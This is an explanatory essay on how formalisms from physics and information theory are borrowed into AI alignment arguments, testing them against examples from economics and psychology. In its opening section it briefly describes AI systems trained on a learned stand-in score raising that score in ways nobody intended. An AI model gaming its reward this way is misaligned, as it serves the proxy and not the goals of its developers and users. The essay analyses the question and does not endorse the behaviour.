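# Borrowed physics and information theory in AI alignment: how to tell when a formalism clarifies and when it misleads

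## What an imported formalism is and which quantities are borrowed most

An imported formalism is mathematics developed for one field, the source, and used to reason about another, the target. Such borrowing is common and often works. Herfeld's *Model Transfer in Science* gives the example of the Lotka–Volterra equations, which describe how predator and prey populations rise and fall, and which researchers have since used for the growth of cancer cells and the business cycle. Writers on AI alignment borrow mostly from physics (entropy, free energy), information theory (divergence, channel capacity) and cybernetics, the study of control and feedback.

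Alignment means making AI systems act on the goals and limits their developers or users intend. This is hard partly because developers cannot write down everything they want. They instead train a system on a stand-in, such as a score learned from human ratings, and the system may raise the score in ways nobody wanted. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026), a paper on robots with open-ended learning, treats full alignment as impossible in theory and in practice, and proposes asking instead which incidents a society could accept. Misalignment has no agreed unit, which probably explains some of the appeal of physics, where quantities have units and the laws have been tested.

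A typical borrowed claim is that misalignment grows like entropy. *The Second Law of Intelligence* (Fadli, 2025) makes nearly this claim. It proposes that unconstrained AI obeys a law like the second law of thermodynamics, in which "ethical entropy", a measure of divergence from intended goals, rises by itself unless someone keeps supplying "alignment work". Fadli argues that far more settings of a network's parameters give misaligned behaviour than give perfect alignment, and training is noisy, so the network should drift into the larger, misaligned region much as a gas fills a room. Fadli adds that the analogy is "not merely metaphorical". Whether that is right depends on which of two quantities "entropy" refers to.

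### The informational quantities

Claude Shannon introduced the informational one in 1948, for messages sent over a channel. For outcomes with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

The term −log p is the surprise of an outcome, large when the outcome is unlikely, and H is the average surprise. Base-2 logarithms give H in bits and natural logarithms give it in nats; one bit is 0.693 nats. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bits. H is zero when the outcome is certain, and with n possible outcomes it has a maximum of log n, when all are equally likely. Frigg and Werndl (2011), in *Entropy*, list five axioms that together single out this formula, none of which involves heat, matter or time. Two of them are that the information from independent messages adds up and that regrouping the outcomes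 does not change the total.

Fadli defines ethical entropy as Shannon entropy over a finite list of goals a system might pursue. Fadli's simulation starts with a model that puts 90 percent of its probability on the intended goal, which gives an entropy of 0.32 nats, the same as that of a 90/10 coin.

Entropy takes no account of which outcome is which. A coin with 90 percent heads and a coin with 90 percent tails both have 0.47 bits. To tell them apart one needs the KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler), which compares two distributions over the same outcomes:

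D(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log (pᵢ/qᵢ)

The KL divergence D(p‖q) is the average extra surprise per outcome for someone who believes q when p is true. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time and someone believes it is fair, the extra surprise is 0.53 bits per toss. If the coin is fair and they believe it lands heads 90% of the time, the extra surprise is 0.74 bits. The order of p and q therefore matters, so D is not a distance in the everyday sense. Mistaking the 90% heads coin for one that lands tails 90% of the time gives 2.54 bits. D is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal.

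Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the entropy of another. Suppose half of a model's answers are acceptable, and a checker correctly labels 90% of the acceptable answers and 90% of the unacceptable ones. Before seeing the label, a reader has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether an answer is acceptable. Afterwards 0.47 bits remain, so the label provides 0.53 bits of information. If the checker chose labels by tossing a coin, they would provide none. Channel capacity, which is also often borrowed, is the largest mutual information a channel allows between its input and output.

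### The physical quantities

Thermodynamic entropy is about a century older, and physicists first defined it through heat. When a body takes in heat Q slowly and reversibly at temperature T, its entropy rises by Q/T: 300 joules at 300 kelvin add 1 joule per kelvin. Frigg and Werndl point out that this quantity has no intuitive reading as disorder or randomness, whatever popular accounts make of it. The reading in terms of numbers comes from statistical mechanics, which explains bulk matter by its particles. There

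S = k ln W

where W counts the microscopic states compatible with what one measures from outside, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Let a gas of N molecules expand into double the volume. Each molecule has twice as many places to be, W grows by a factor of 2ᴺ, and S rises by Nk ln 2, about 5.8 joules per kelvin for a mole of gas.

Free energy puts energy and entropy on one scale:

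F = U − TS

with U the internal energy. A system held at constant temperature and volume settles where F is lowest. Take a chain molecule with one folded shape of energy zero and a thousand unfolded shapes, each of energy E. The folded form has F = 0, the unfolded form F = E − kT ln 1000, or E − 6.9kT. The thousand shapes beat the single one only if E is below 6.9kT. So even in physics the more numerous states do not win automatically. Numbers settle the matter alone only where the states all have the same energy.

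Fadli borrows this form too, in an "alignment energy". Its effective temperature is proportional to the variance of the training noise, and its effective Boltzmann constant converts the entropy to units of energy. Statisticians also use the name "free energy" without any physics. Variational free energy, for example, is an upper bound on the surprise of an observation.

### What the two entropies share

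Shannon entropy and thermodynamic entropy share a formula. If the pᵢ are the probabilities of a physical system's microscopic states, then −k Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ is the entropy used in J. Willard Gibbs's version of statistical mechanics, and Frigg and Werndl locate the link between the two notions there. Attard (2024), in *Information vs Thermodynamic Entropy*, separates them more strictly than textbooks usually do, as Attard acknowledges. On this view, Shannon's quantity requires only probabilities, while the physical one also requires the weights of the states, which come from measurement or from the laws of motion. The two then differ by the average entropy of the microstates themselves. This disagreement doesn't affect the borrowed sentence about misalignment, because on either view the probabilities must range over states of a physical system, and a list of goals is not a set of such states.

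The second law of thermodynamics doesn't apply to a system just because the entropy formula does. Under the law, the entropy of an isolated system can't decrease. A refrigerator can lower the entropy of its contents because it draws power and releases heat into the kitchen. A model in training is also far from isolated, since it receives data and corrections at every step, even when those corrections push it towards a flawed score.

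The law also rests on physical dynamics, the way collisions carry a gas from one microscopic state to the next. Shannon entropy has no built-in direction in time. Attard's example is the paper itself, whose last page is roughly as uncertain for the reader as its first. Shannon entropy is guaranteed never to fall only if each step mixes the probabilities by a table of weights in which every row and every column sums to one. Suppose the 90/10 coin swaps heads and tails with probability 0.1 at each step. After one step the odds are 82/18, and the entropy has risen from 0.47 to 0.68 bits, on its way to 1. If instead tails can turn into heads but heads can't turn into tails, heads becomes nearly certain and the entropy goes to zero. Anyone who wants a second law for goals has to show that training resembles the swapping rule.

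Without such a premise, we can't even tell from the word "entropy" whether failure should raise or lower it. Fadli described alignment failure as rising entropy. A month later, *Entropy Collapse* (Truong and Truong, 2025) described falling entropy as a universal failure mode of intelligent systems. Both descriptions could be right if they refer to different entropies.

### What philosophers of science add

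The philosopher Mary Hesse distinguished formal from material analogies between fields, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains. A formal analogy holds when the same equations describe both fields. For example, the voltage difference along a wire equals current times resistance (Ohm's law), and the pressure difference along a pipe equals flow rate times a constant (Poiseuille's law). A material analogy is a similarity between observable properties, such as the one between echoes and reflections, which people noticed long before they had a theory of sound or light.

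A formal analogy can support real inferences, or it can be worthless. Engineers have worked out the stresses in a planned structure from the flow of water through a system of pipes, because the same equations describe both. But "has the same colour as", applied to swans, and "is congruent with", applied to line segments, also obey the same three logical rules, and the fact that same-coloured swans form flocks is no reason to expect congruent line segments to occur in clusters. The philosopher John Norton concludes that no general rule justifies such inferences, and that each must be justified by facts specific to the target.

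Herfeld's survey covers later work on what moves when a model changes fields. Paul Humphreys held that it is often just a mathematical form, and that the move is justified only if the assumptions used to construct the form hold in the new field. Different assumptions can produce the same form, so a good fit doesn't show that the original assumptions hold. For example, many networks have a few hubs with very many links. A well-known model produces this pattern by having new nodes tend to link to nodes that already have many links, but finding the pattern in a network doesn't show that the network grew that way.

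Tarja Knuuttila and Andrea Loettgers think that fields borrow not just equations but "model templates", which combine a mathematical structure with a general idea of what it describes. The Ising model, from the physics of magnets, carries the idea of many units that each influence their neighbours, and that idea helped it spread to neuroscience and the study of societies. Justin Price adds the idea of a "landing zone", a system in the new field that contains the kinds of things the template describes. For ethical entropy, the landing zone would be a set of goals that a model really has, with probabilities that observers can recover from its behaviour. Fadli suggests recovering them by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from actions. Whether there is a definite set to recover is an open question that can't be settled with equations from thermodynamics.

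Models usually change when they move between fields. *Model Transfer as a Case of Interdisciplinary Research in Science* (Herfeld and Peruzzi, 2026) sketches a taxonomy of the modifications that make a model usable in a new field. Biologists who took game theory from economics, for instance, gradually replaced its players, strategies and payoffs with concepts of their own. A model imported without such changes deserves some suspicion, particularly when the two subjects are as different as the behavior of gases and the goals of AI systems.

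### Three grades of import

The strongest grade is a derivation: the same mathematics, with premises that hold in the target. *A Mathematical Theory of Value* (2026) contains one. An agent spreads its bets over possible outcomes in proportion to its beliefs p, against a baseline r, while the outcomes really follow q. Its average growth is then exactly

Σ q log (p/r) = D(q‖r) − D(q‖p)

that is, what a perfect forecaster would gain, minus the cost of the agent's error. With the 90/10 coin and an even baseline, correct beliefs gain 0.53 bits per toss, and an agent convinced that the coin is 90 percent tails loses 2.01. Nobody needs to run an experiment on this; given the betting set-up, it is algebra. The paper calls the error term "dissipation from misalignment" and the result a second law of value, while stating that it is no corollary of statistical mechanics. The names deserve less trust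 than the identity. D(q‖p) measures how wrong the agent is about the world, so an agent with perfect beliefs and terrible goals has no dissipation at all. And the inequality D ≥ 0 holds at every instant, whereas the second law of physics is about change over time.

The next level down is for models whose premises still need testing. Fadli presents the second law of intelligence as a theorem, but it belongs at this level. The law sets the change in entropy equal to a production rate σ minus alignment work γ, and σ is never negative, so entropy cannot fall when γ is zero. The sign of σ rests on the premise that training noise and flawed rewards spread an AI model's goals out and never narrow them. Fadli's simulation cannot test that premise, because it runs the same equation with values inserted for a model of 7 billion parameters. Entropy rises from 0.32 to 1.69 nats without alignment work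 and falls to 0.00 with enough of it, as the equation requires. A follow-up, *Entropy-Based Measurement of Value Drift and Alignment Work in Large Language Models* (Fadli, 2025), does turn the quantity into a score for real transcripts.

Premises in this grade can also be choices. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024) expresses a version of Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, that a robot must not let humans come to harm, in a formalism built on variational free energy. An agent protecting several people needs a joint distribution over their well-being, and the paper leaves the choice of distribution open as an ethical and societal question.

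The weakest grade is a comparison without a derivation. Liu (2026), in *Intelligence Entropy Principle and the ADE Stability Engineering Framework*, writes the disorder of a team of AI agents as S(t) = S₀e^(αt), citing the second law, but calls this an engineering principle rather than a law of physics. The second law gives a direction of change but no exponential rate, and a quantity that grows without limit cannot be Shannon entropy over a fixed list of n outcomes, which is at most log n. The stability proof that follows shows only that an exponential with a negative exponent shrinks. Liu also reports that 69 to 98 percent of messages between agents silently failed in about 100,000 trials, and that a verification step reduced this to zero. This result does not depend on the entropy formula, so the formula is decorative with respect to it. The exponential could still be justified if someone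 measured disorder over time and found that it followed that curve rather than, say, a straight line.

Shannon saw the risk early. In a 1956 note that Noll, in *Claude E. Shannon*, quotes, Shannon warned that information theory had "perhaps been ballooned to an importance beyond its actual accomplishments". To place a particular argument in one of the grades, a reader can work through these checks in order:

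1. Match each borrowed term to something in the new field.
2. If there is no derivation, test the analogy by its predictions.
3. Check that the quantity measures what its name says.
4. Ask what the argument counts when it appeals to numbers of possible states.
5. Read the theorem and not its title.
6. Work out when a limit applies, such as requisite variety, the cybernetic bound on what a regulator with few responses can control.
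7. Ask which observations the formalism rules out.
8. Derive a number and measure it.
9. Check that the conditions of the derivation hold in the target.

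## Match each borrowed term to something in the new field: physics in economics

The first check uses a two-column table that lists each term from the source field beside what it stands for in the target field. If a term has no counterpart, any conclusion that depends on it is unsupported.

Economists have borrowed from physics since the 1870s and have argued about it for nearly as long, so their case is unusually well documented. In 1892 the economist Irving Fisher, in *Mathematical Investigations in the Theory of Value and Prices*, listed the words that the subject had already taken from mechanics: equilibrium, elasticity, inflation, friction and a dozen others. Fisher then wrote out the two columns. In them "utility" is the satisfaction a person gets from goods, "marginal utility" is the satisfaction added by a little more of one good, and "disutility" is the burden of producing the goods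 or paying for them. The core of Fisher's table is this:

| In mechanics | In economics |
|---|---|
| A particle | An individual |
| Space | Commodity |
| Force | Marginal utility or disutility |
| Work | Disutility |
| Energy | Utility |
| Work or energy = force × space | Disutility or utility = marginal utility × commodity |
| Equilibrium where net energy is greatest | Equilibrium where gain is greatest |

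A particle rests where the forces on it balance along every axis, much as a shopper stops buying bread where the satisfaction from a little more equals the burden of paying for it. The calculus is the same in both cases, and every physics term in Fisher's table has an economic counterpart.

Fisher's printed table omits two rows that a physicist would expect. One is kinetic energy, the energy of motion, and the other is the conservation of energy, the law that total energy stays constant. Some later accounts add them. Shells and Pebbles' *The History of Mathematics in Economics I* credits Fisher with pairing kinetic energy with total expenditure, and the conservation of energy with a constant sum of utility and expenditure. The pairing of kinetic energy with expenditure does appear in the historian Philip Mirowski's reconstruction of another early mathematical economist, Léon Walras, which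 emptywheel's *Deconstructing Neoclassical Utility* quotes. In that reconstruction, prices correspond to force, and expenditure is the sum of price times quantity.

### Mirowski's charge

Mirowski's book *More Heat than Light* (1989) is the best-known attack on economics' borrowing from physics. As the economist Wade Hands summarises it in *More Light and Less Heat* (1992), the book argues that the founders of neoclassical economics, which explains prices by the choices of people maximising utility, took the energy physics of their day and replaced "energy" with "utility". Mirowski calls this a "brazen daylight robbery". He objects that the mathematics came with a conserved quantity and the economists had nothing to match it.

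A one-kilogram ball held ten metres above the ground has about 98 joules of potential energy. Halfway down it has 49 joules of potential energy and 49 of kinetic energy, and just before it lands all 98 are kinetic. The two energies can be added because both are measured in joules. In the economic version, utility and expenditure would add up to a constant, but expenditure is measured in money and utility is not, so they cannot be added to give a conserved total.

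The same test of units is useful for Fadli's law of ethical entropy, which subtracts "alignment work" from a rate of entropy production. In physics, work is energy, which must be divided by a temperature before it can be subtracted from entropy. Fadli's "work" must therefore be a rate of entropy removal. The name is harmless as long as nobody concludes from it that alignment requires a minimum amount of energy.

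How much the empty row matters depends on what economists use the mathematics for. The shape of a bowl is enough to work out where a ball will come to rest in it, but describing how the ball moves on its way there also requires kinetic energy. Fisher's table is about equilibrium, and it is nearly complete for that purpose. The empty row becomes a problem in a theory of how prices move when markets are out of balance, which is where economists ran into trouble.

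### Integrability

Mirowski's technical argument depends on integrability. In mechanics, a force field has a potential energy only if the work done between two points is the same along every path. When utility is modeled on potential energy, a shopper has a total utility only if the order in which the goods arrive makes no difference.

Suppose that the marginal utility of bread equals the amount of cheese someone has, while the marginal utility of cheese is always 1. The person has one unit of each and receives one more of each. If the bread comes first, it adds 1 and the cheese adds 1, for a total gain of 2. If the cheese comes first, it adds 1 and the bread then adds 2, for a total gain of 3. No function of the two quantities can give both answers. Comparing the two orders isn't necessary to show this, because a total utility function can exist only if each good has the same effect on the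 other's marginal utility. Here, more cheese raises the marginal utility of bread, but more bread doesn't change the marginal utility of cheese.

According to Shells and Pebbles, Mirowski suggests that the physicist J. Willard Gibbs, Fisher's teacher, probably raised this problem and that Fisher did not see the point. That is hard to believe, because Fisher states the conditions for integration and adds that where they fail there is "no such quantity as total utility or gain". Fisher answered that explaining prices does not require the total. It requires only the direction of the arrow at each point, which depends on the ratio of the marginal utilities and not on their size.

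In the bread and cheese example, dividing both marginal utilities by the amount of cheese makes them 1 for bread and 1/cheese for cheese. Their ratio is unchanged, so the person makes the same choices at every set of prices. But there is now a total utility, bread plus the natural logarithm of cheese, and the two extra units add 1.69 to it in either order. Such a rescaling always exists, at least locally, for two goods with smooth preferences, but it may not exist for three or more, so integrability is then a substantial claim about the person.

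Hands accepts much of Mirowski's history but thinks that the argument runs together two conditions. Economists normally use the weaker one. It concerns how the demand for one good responds to the price of another, once the consumer has had compensation for the lost purchasing power. If these responses are equal in both directions for every pair of goods, and have the right signs, then some utility function lies behind the purchases. The energy metaphor needs more than that. Prices themselves must be the slopes of utility, as forces are the slopes of potential energy. With pᵢ the price the consumer would pay for good i when holding quantities x, this requires

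∂pᵢ/∂xⱼ = ∂pⱼ/∂xᵢ

for every pair. Outside special cases, Hands notes, all goods would then have the same income elasticity, meaning that a rise in income would raise purchases of each by the same percentage. A household that spent twice as much would buy twice as much salt. That is false, so economists could not adopt the stronger condition, and they had to do without the results that it would have given them.

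Hands traces two later disappointments to this gap. The economist Paul Samuelson hoped that if prices return to equilibrium after a disturbance, one could work out which way the equilibrium moves when, say, a tax changes. This "correspondence principle" holds only in special cases. In the 1970s, several theorists showed that the standard assumptions about individual consumers put almost no restrictions on the demand of a whole market, which may have many equilibria or unstable ones. Neither problem would arise under the stronger condition, because prices would move along the slope of a single surface, like a ball in a bowl. Both problems concern motion, for which Fisher's table has empty rows.

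### The replies

Hands still doesn't consider neoclassical economics a failed copy of physics, because the energy metaphor was one influence among several. Others included Adam Smith's invisible hand, the conviction that only individuals cause economic events, and casual evidence. When economists wrote down a rule for prices out of equilibrium, they had prices rise when demand exceeds supply because that is what happens in most markets, and they didn't need the energy metaphor to work that out.

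In *A Comment on Philip Mirowski's Analysis of Utility Theory*, Mouchot (1998) objects that Mirowski goes beyond what the founders said. Jevons, Walras, Pareto and Fisher all noted the likeness between their equations and those of physics (Carl Menger, another founder, did not), but Mirowski holds that the early model was purely a transposition of physics. *How Influential Was Mechanics in the Development of Neoclassical Economics?* (2010) examines the work of eight economists and concludes that the influence was modest in practice. It also asks whether economics needs some mathematics designed for its own purposes.

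Mirowski has not changed his position. In a 2025 interview in *JHET Interviews*, Hands records Mirowski's complaint that economists met the evidence with "I simply don't believe it". Mirowski also says that whether a scientific metaphor can be "true" in a new context is not of primary significance for tracing how ideas travel. That may well be right for a historian, but a reader judging an argument needs to know first whether the formalism fits, which doesn't depend on whether it was stolen. Hands seems to have the stronger case on fit. The static theory of choice has economic counterparts for the terms it borrows, but the stronger claim that utility behaves like potential energy is contradicted by a fact about household budgets.

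### A principle that did transfer

Samuelson's own best borrowing from thermodynamics was Le Chatelier's principle, which dates from the 1880s. Textbooks usually present it as the idea that a system in equilibrium shifts to resist whatever is done to it. In his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics*, Samuelson (1970) found this too vague to use and restated it with a balloon. Under the same added pressure, the balloon shrinks less if its surface is insulated, so that the heat stays in, than if it can settle at room temperature. For air, a 10 percent rise in pressure cuts the volume by 6.6 percent with the heat kept in and by 9.1 percent at constant temperature.

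Edwin Bidwell Wilson, a student of Gibbs who taught Samuelson at Harvard, remarked that the fall in volume as pressure rises is more a theorem about concave surfaces, which curve downwards like a dome, than about thermodynamics. The theorem therefore also applies outside thermodynamics, to any problem of finding the top of such a surface.

A firm that chooses its inputs for maximum profit has such a problem. Let v₁ be the amount of labour and v₂ the amount of land, with prices p₁ and p₂, and let revenue be

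R = a·v − ½ vᵀAv, with A = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]

With both entries of a set to 10, this is 10v₁ + 10v₂ − v₁² − v₁v₂ − v₂². The firm hires each input until the last unit brings in exactly what it costs:

10 − 2v₁ − v₂ = p₁
10 − v₁ − 2v₂ = p₂

At prices of 1 and 1, the firm uses 3 units each of labour and land. If the price of labour then rises to 2 and the firm cannot change its land, only the first equation applies, and labour falls to 2.5. If the firm can change its land, both equations apply, so labour falls to 2.333 and land rises to 3.333. The price rise therefore cuts labour by 0.5 in the short run and by 0.667 in the long run.

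In this firm the two inputs are substitutes, because more land makes labour less useful. Changing the off-diagonal entries of A from 1 to −1 makes them complements, like pumps and the insecticide they spray. The firm then starts with 9 units of each. When labour becomes more expensive, the firm cuts it by 0.5 to 8.5 if land is fixed, and by 0.667 to 8.333 if land can change. These cuts are the same size as before, but in the second case land now falls, to 8.667.

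One might have expected substitutes and complements to behave differently here, and the algebra shows why they do not. The response of labour to its own price is

−1/A₁₁ with land fixed, and −1/(A₁₁ − A₁₂²/A₂₂) with land free.

The term linking the two inputs, A₁₂, appears only squared, so its sign doesn't matter. When labour becomes more expensive, the firm takes on land if the inputs are substitutes and gives up land if they are complements. Either change makes labour less useful, which adds to the firm's initial cut in labour.

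The theorem holds only if the surface is a dome, which for two inputs means that A₁₁ and A₂₂ are positive and A₁₁A₂₂ is larger than A₁₂². If the off-diagonal 1 is replaced with 3, this condition fails, so the equations no longer locate a maximum and the theorem does not apply. The long-run formula still gives a value, +0.4, as if the firm would hire more labour because labour had become more expensive.

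The same mathematics gives a prediction that common sense does not. In the firm with substitutes, raising the price of labour by 1 increases the use of land by 0.333, and raising the price of land by 1 increases the use of labour by the same amount. Samuelson's example is a firm that buys fertilizer and caviar. If a higher fertilizer price makes the firm buy more caviar, then a higher caviar price must make it buy more fertilizer. Samuelson could predict this without seeing the experiment. The equality follows from the mathematics without being separately assumed, and purchasing records could contradict it.

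This is the same strict condition that failed for consumers. The firm's input prices are the slopes of its revenue with respect to each input, as the energy metaphor requires, and the units match because revenue and cost are both in money. The firm also has no fixed budget, so it has none of the income effects that spoil the match for households. A borrowed formalism can therefore fit one part of a field without fitting another.

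### Matching relations and matching things

In the same lecture, Samuelson was scathing about economists who look for counterparts of physical quantities. He had refereed many "dreary papers" whose authors were looking for counterparts to entropy or to a form of energy. He considered a "law of conservation of purchasing power" a spurious imitation of physics, and talk of a Heisenberg principle in society a figure of speech at best.

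This is consistent with Samuelson's application of a law of thermodynamics to the hiring of labour. Samuelson claimed that wages relate to labour as pressure relates to volume, not that labour is a kind of volume. Each pair is linked through the slopes of a function that has a maximum. The table for Le Chatelier's principle is therefore short. It needs an objective, some quantities to choose, a price for each and a constraint that can be imposed or lifted, and a firm has all of these. The table can leave out entropy because the proof doesn't depend on what entropy is.

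Still, the scorn was probably too sweeping. Smith and Foley (2008) looked for economies that match thermodynamics exactly, and found that the match holds when everyone's preferences are quasi-linear in some good, so that each further unit of that good adds the same utility. The rescaled bread and cheese are an example. If shops quote prices in bread, the prices are 1 and 1/cheese, exactly the slopes of utility. The drawback of the assumption is that, beyond a certain point, a person who grows richer buys more bread but no more cheese. *Thermal Macroeconomics* (2024) instead borrows the method of classical thermodynamics, which derives relations between large-scale quantities without a theory of the particles, to study whole economies without building them up from individual decisions. Samuelson's objection to forced analogies applies to such work only if the borrowed terms lack counterparts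 in economics, which has to be checked row by row.

### From a tautology to a test

A full table is not enough. "Utility" had its row from the start, and yet by the 1930s, in Samuelson's account, the theory was turning into a "sterile tautology". Economists insisted that people maximise their utility. Asked what utility was, they replied that people would not have acted as they did unless it gave them the most satisfaction. Cancel the word from both sides, Samuelson remarked, and what remains is that people do what they do. (Critics bring a similar charge against the free energy principle in neuroscience.)

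Samuelson's solution, revealed preference, was to ask which purchases a maximiser could not make. Suppose apples cost $1 and pears $2 in the first week, and a shopper spends $10 on 2 apples and 4 pears. A basket of 4 apples and 2 pears would have cost only $8, so the shopper must rank the basket with more pears higher. In the second week the prices are swapped, and the same shopper spends $10 on 4 apples and 2 pears. The first week's basket would now have cost only $8, so the shopper must rank the basket with more apples higher. No fixed ranking of baskets allows both, so a maximiser could not have made this pair of purchases.

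With P for prices and Q for quantities, a maximiser can't have both P₁·Q₂ < P₁·Q₁ and P₂·Q₁ < P₂·Q₂. This is one form of the weak axiom of revealed preference, which doesn't involve satisfaction or any way of measuring it. There would have been no contradiction if the shopper had bought the baskets in the opposite order, each for $8 when the other cost $10.

With more than two goods, a shopper may reveal a preference for basket A over B, B over C and C over A, even though no two of the baskets conflict directly. Samuelson conjectured that ruling out every such cycle would also rule out failures of integrability, but could not prove it. Hendrik Houthakker proved it using what economists call the strong axiom. Economists could then check purchase records for the condition that Fisher had stated about lines of force.

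The test assumes that tastes don't change between the two weeks. Someone who wants to save the theory can always say that the shopper stopped liking pears, and if they excuse every violation this way, the theory is a tautology again. Revealed preference makes the excuse visible, so critics can ask an economist who uses it for other evidence that tastes changed. Samuelson complained in the lecture that people on both sides of the debate over whether corporations maximise profits never asked what observable difference it would make.

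### Mathiness

In *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth* (2015), the economist Paul Romer uses "mathiness" to describe writing that mixes words and symbols as good theory does, but connects them so loosely that a reader can slip from a statement about the equations to a statement about the world. His example of a well-connected term is "capital" in Robert Solow's 1956 growth model, which refers to a variable in the equations, a series in the national accounts, and machines and buildings that anyone can go and see. He contrasts it with "location", an input in a 2010 model by Ellen McGrattan and Edward Prescott. Romer objects that location has no unit of measurement and refers to nothing a person could observe, and that the model just assumes a country's supply of it is proportional to its population.

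In the two columns, "location" has a symbol on the left but only a word on the right, with no unit. The missing unit does no harm if multiplying "location" by a constant leaves the model's results unchanged. Utility has no natural unit either, and Fisher showed that the theory of prices could manage without one because no conclusion about prices depended on it. The link between "location" and population is harder to defend. It implies that a country with more children and pensioners, but the same number of workers, has more of this input and should produce more. That is an assumption about the world, and it needs its own justification or measurement.

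## Test an analogy that has no derivation by its predictions

With some borrowed formulas, unlike with "location", anyone can measure the terms, but nobody can say why the formula should hold. People sometimes guess the right equation long before they can explain it, so such a formula should be judged by its predictions rather than rejected at once. The predictions are most informative when researchers measure each variable without using the formula, fix the prediction before they see the data, and compare the result with that of a simpler model. On this test, the gravity equation of trade did well, information theory in psychology had some successes, and catastrophe theory mostly did badly.

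### The gravity equation of trade

In Newton's law of gravitation, the pull between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. In 1962 the economist Jan Tinbergen, who had trained as a physicist, fitted an equation of the same shape to trade between countries:

X = A Yᵢ^α Yⱼ^β / d^θ

X is the value of exports from country i to country j, Yᵢ and Yⱼ are the two national incomes, d is the distance between the countries, and A is a constant. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so economists can estimate the exponents by ordinary regression. The exponent θ is the distance effect. If θ is 1, countries twice as far apart trade half as much, other things being equal.

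If trade followed Newton's exponent of 2, doubling the distance would leave a quarter of the trade. Disdier and Head (2008), in *The Puzzling Persistence of the Distance Effect on Bilateral Trade*, collected 1,467 estimates of the exponent θ from 103 papers and found an average of about 0.9, which means that doubling the distance leaves 54 percent of the trade. The equation borrowed from physics therefore had about the right form but the wrong exponent.

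Tinbergen fitted the exponents to the data, so the first fit was a weak test. The later papers tested the equation harder by applying it to other countries and decades. Customs offices record trade, statisticians estimate national income and maps give distances, so every variable can be measured without the equation. Economists who borrowed the concept of energy had no such independent measure of utility. The estimates also clearly favour the gravity equation over an obvious simpler model, in which only the size of the two economies matters and θ is zero.

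The distance effect has not faded, which surprised many economists. Disdier and Head found that it rose around the middle of the twentieth century and stayed high, even after they allowed for differences in samples and methods. In an undergraduate thesis, *The Persistence of the Distance Effect in Trade*, Dhanani (2026) extended the collection to 2,700 estimates from 197 studies and again found no decline. Cheaper transport reduces θ only if long routes become cheaper relative to short ones. If freight rates halve on every route, A changes and θ stays the same.

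The economic derivation came in 1979, from James Anderson. Its simplest version takes three steps. Suppose that each country makes its own distinct goods, and that consumers everywhere spend the same share sᵢ of their income on the goods of country i. Country j then buys sᵢYⱼ from country i. The income of country i is whatever the whole world spends on its goods, so Yᵢ = sᵢY_W, where Y_W is world income. Substituting for sᵢ gives

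Xᵢⱼ = YᵢYⱼ / Y_W

If world income is 100, countries with incomes of 10 and 20 each sell the other goods worth 2. The product of the two incomes, the "masses" in the analogy, comes from shares and adding up, and nothing in the derivation resembles a force.

To bring in distance, the derivation needs trade costs. In 2003 Anderson and Eric van Wincoop published a version in which consumers can switch between the goods of different countries:

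Xᵢⱼ = (YᵢYⱼ / Y_W) × (tᵢⱼ / ΠᵢPⱼ)^(1−σ)

Here tᵢⱼ is the cost of trade between the two countries, and σ > 1 measures how readily buyers switch. Πᵢ and Pⱼ are averages of the trade costs that i faces as a seller and j faces as a buyer, over all their partners. Newton's law has no counterpart to these averages, because the pull between two bodies doesn't depend on where a third one is. Third countries matter a good deal in trade. For example, Australia and New Zealand are far from everyone else, so they trade more with each other than two similar countries would at the same distance in the middle of Europe.

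Leaving the averages out had misled economists. In 1995 John McCallum used a plain gravity equation and found that Canadian provinces traded about 22 times as much with each other as with American states of similar size and distance. Anderson and van Wincoop showed that much of this ratio reflects Canada's small economy. Most of a province's possible customers are across the border, so even a moderate border cost pushes a lot of its trade back into Canada. They estimated that the border cut trade between the two countries by about 44 percent. The analogy had led economists to the data, but they badly misread McCallum's result until they had the derivation.

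### Information theory in psychology

Psychologists took up Shannon's theory within a few years of its publication. The psychologist George Miller described colleagues dropping words such as "noise" and "channel capacity" into surprising contexts, as if they had a new slant on old problems. The engineer John Pierce was harsher in a 1961 passage quoted in Mind Hacks' *Information theory and psychology* (2016), complaining of "new terms" attached to "old and vague ideas" in the hope that they would work by "sympathetic magic".

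Engineers were uneasy too. In 1955 the chairman of their professional group on information theory asked in its newsletter whether the group should extend its interests to fields such as management, biology and psychology. Shannon replied in 1956 with his warning, a note of under 600 words called "The Bandwagon". Noll quotes him as writing that the theory was "not necessarily relevant to such fields as psychology, economics, and other social sciences". Shannon did not rule out such uses, but he argued that experiments, not mathematics, would have to establish whether a person acts like an ideal decoder in a given situation.

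Some psychologists were already doing the experiments. In 1952 W. E. Hick had people watch a set of lamps and press the key that belonged to whichever lamp lit up. The average reaction time followed

T = b log₂(n + 1)

where n is the number of lamps and b was about 0.15 seconds per bit. One lamp therefore takes 0.15 seconds, three take 0.30 and seven take 0.45. Hick read this as a person gaining information at a constant rate. (The extra 1 allows for the uncertainty about whether any lamp will light.)

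A logarithmic curve is not strong evidence for that reading. *Statistical Information and Uncertainty* notes that any function of probability that is additive over independent events has to be logarithmic. Other mechanisms also produce nearly logarithmic curves. Suppose the brain runs one check per lamp, all simultaneously, and responds when the last check finishes. If the checks are independent and their durations are exponentially distributed with mean τ, the expected wait for n lamps is τ(1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n). That is 1.50τ for two lamps, 2.08τ for four and 2.72τ for eight, so each doubling adds about 0.6τ. In an ordinary experiment, this would be hard to tell from Hick's law.

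The two models make different predictions when some lamps light more often than others. With two equally likely lamps the entropy is 1 bit, and with a 90/10 split it is 0.47 bits. At 0.15 seconds per bit, people should respond about 0.08 seconds faster on average in the second case. The model with simultaneous checks predicts no difference, because there are still two lamps. In 1953 Ray Hyman varied the entropy by changing the number of lamps, how often each one lit, and how strongly one lamp predicted the next. Average reaction times lay close to a single straight line when plotted against entropy. This is a success for the borrowed quantity, because counting lamps would not have predicted the result.

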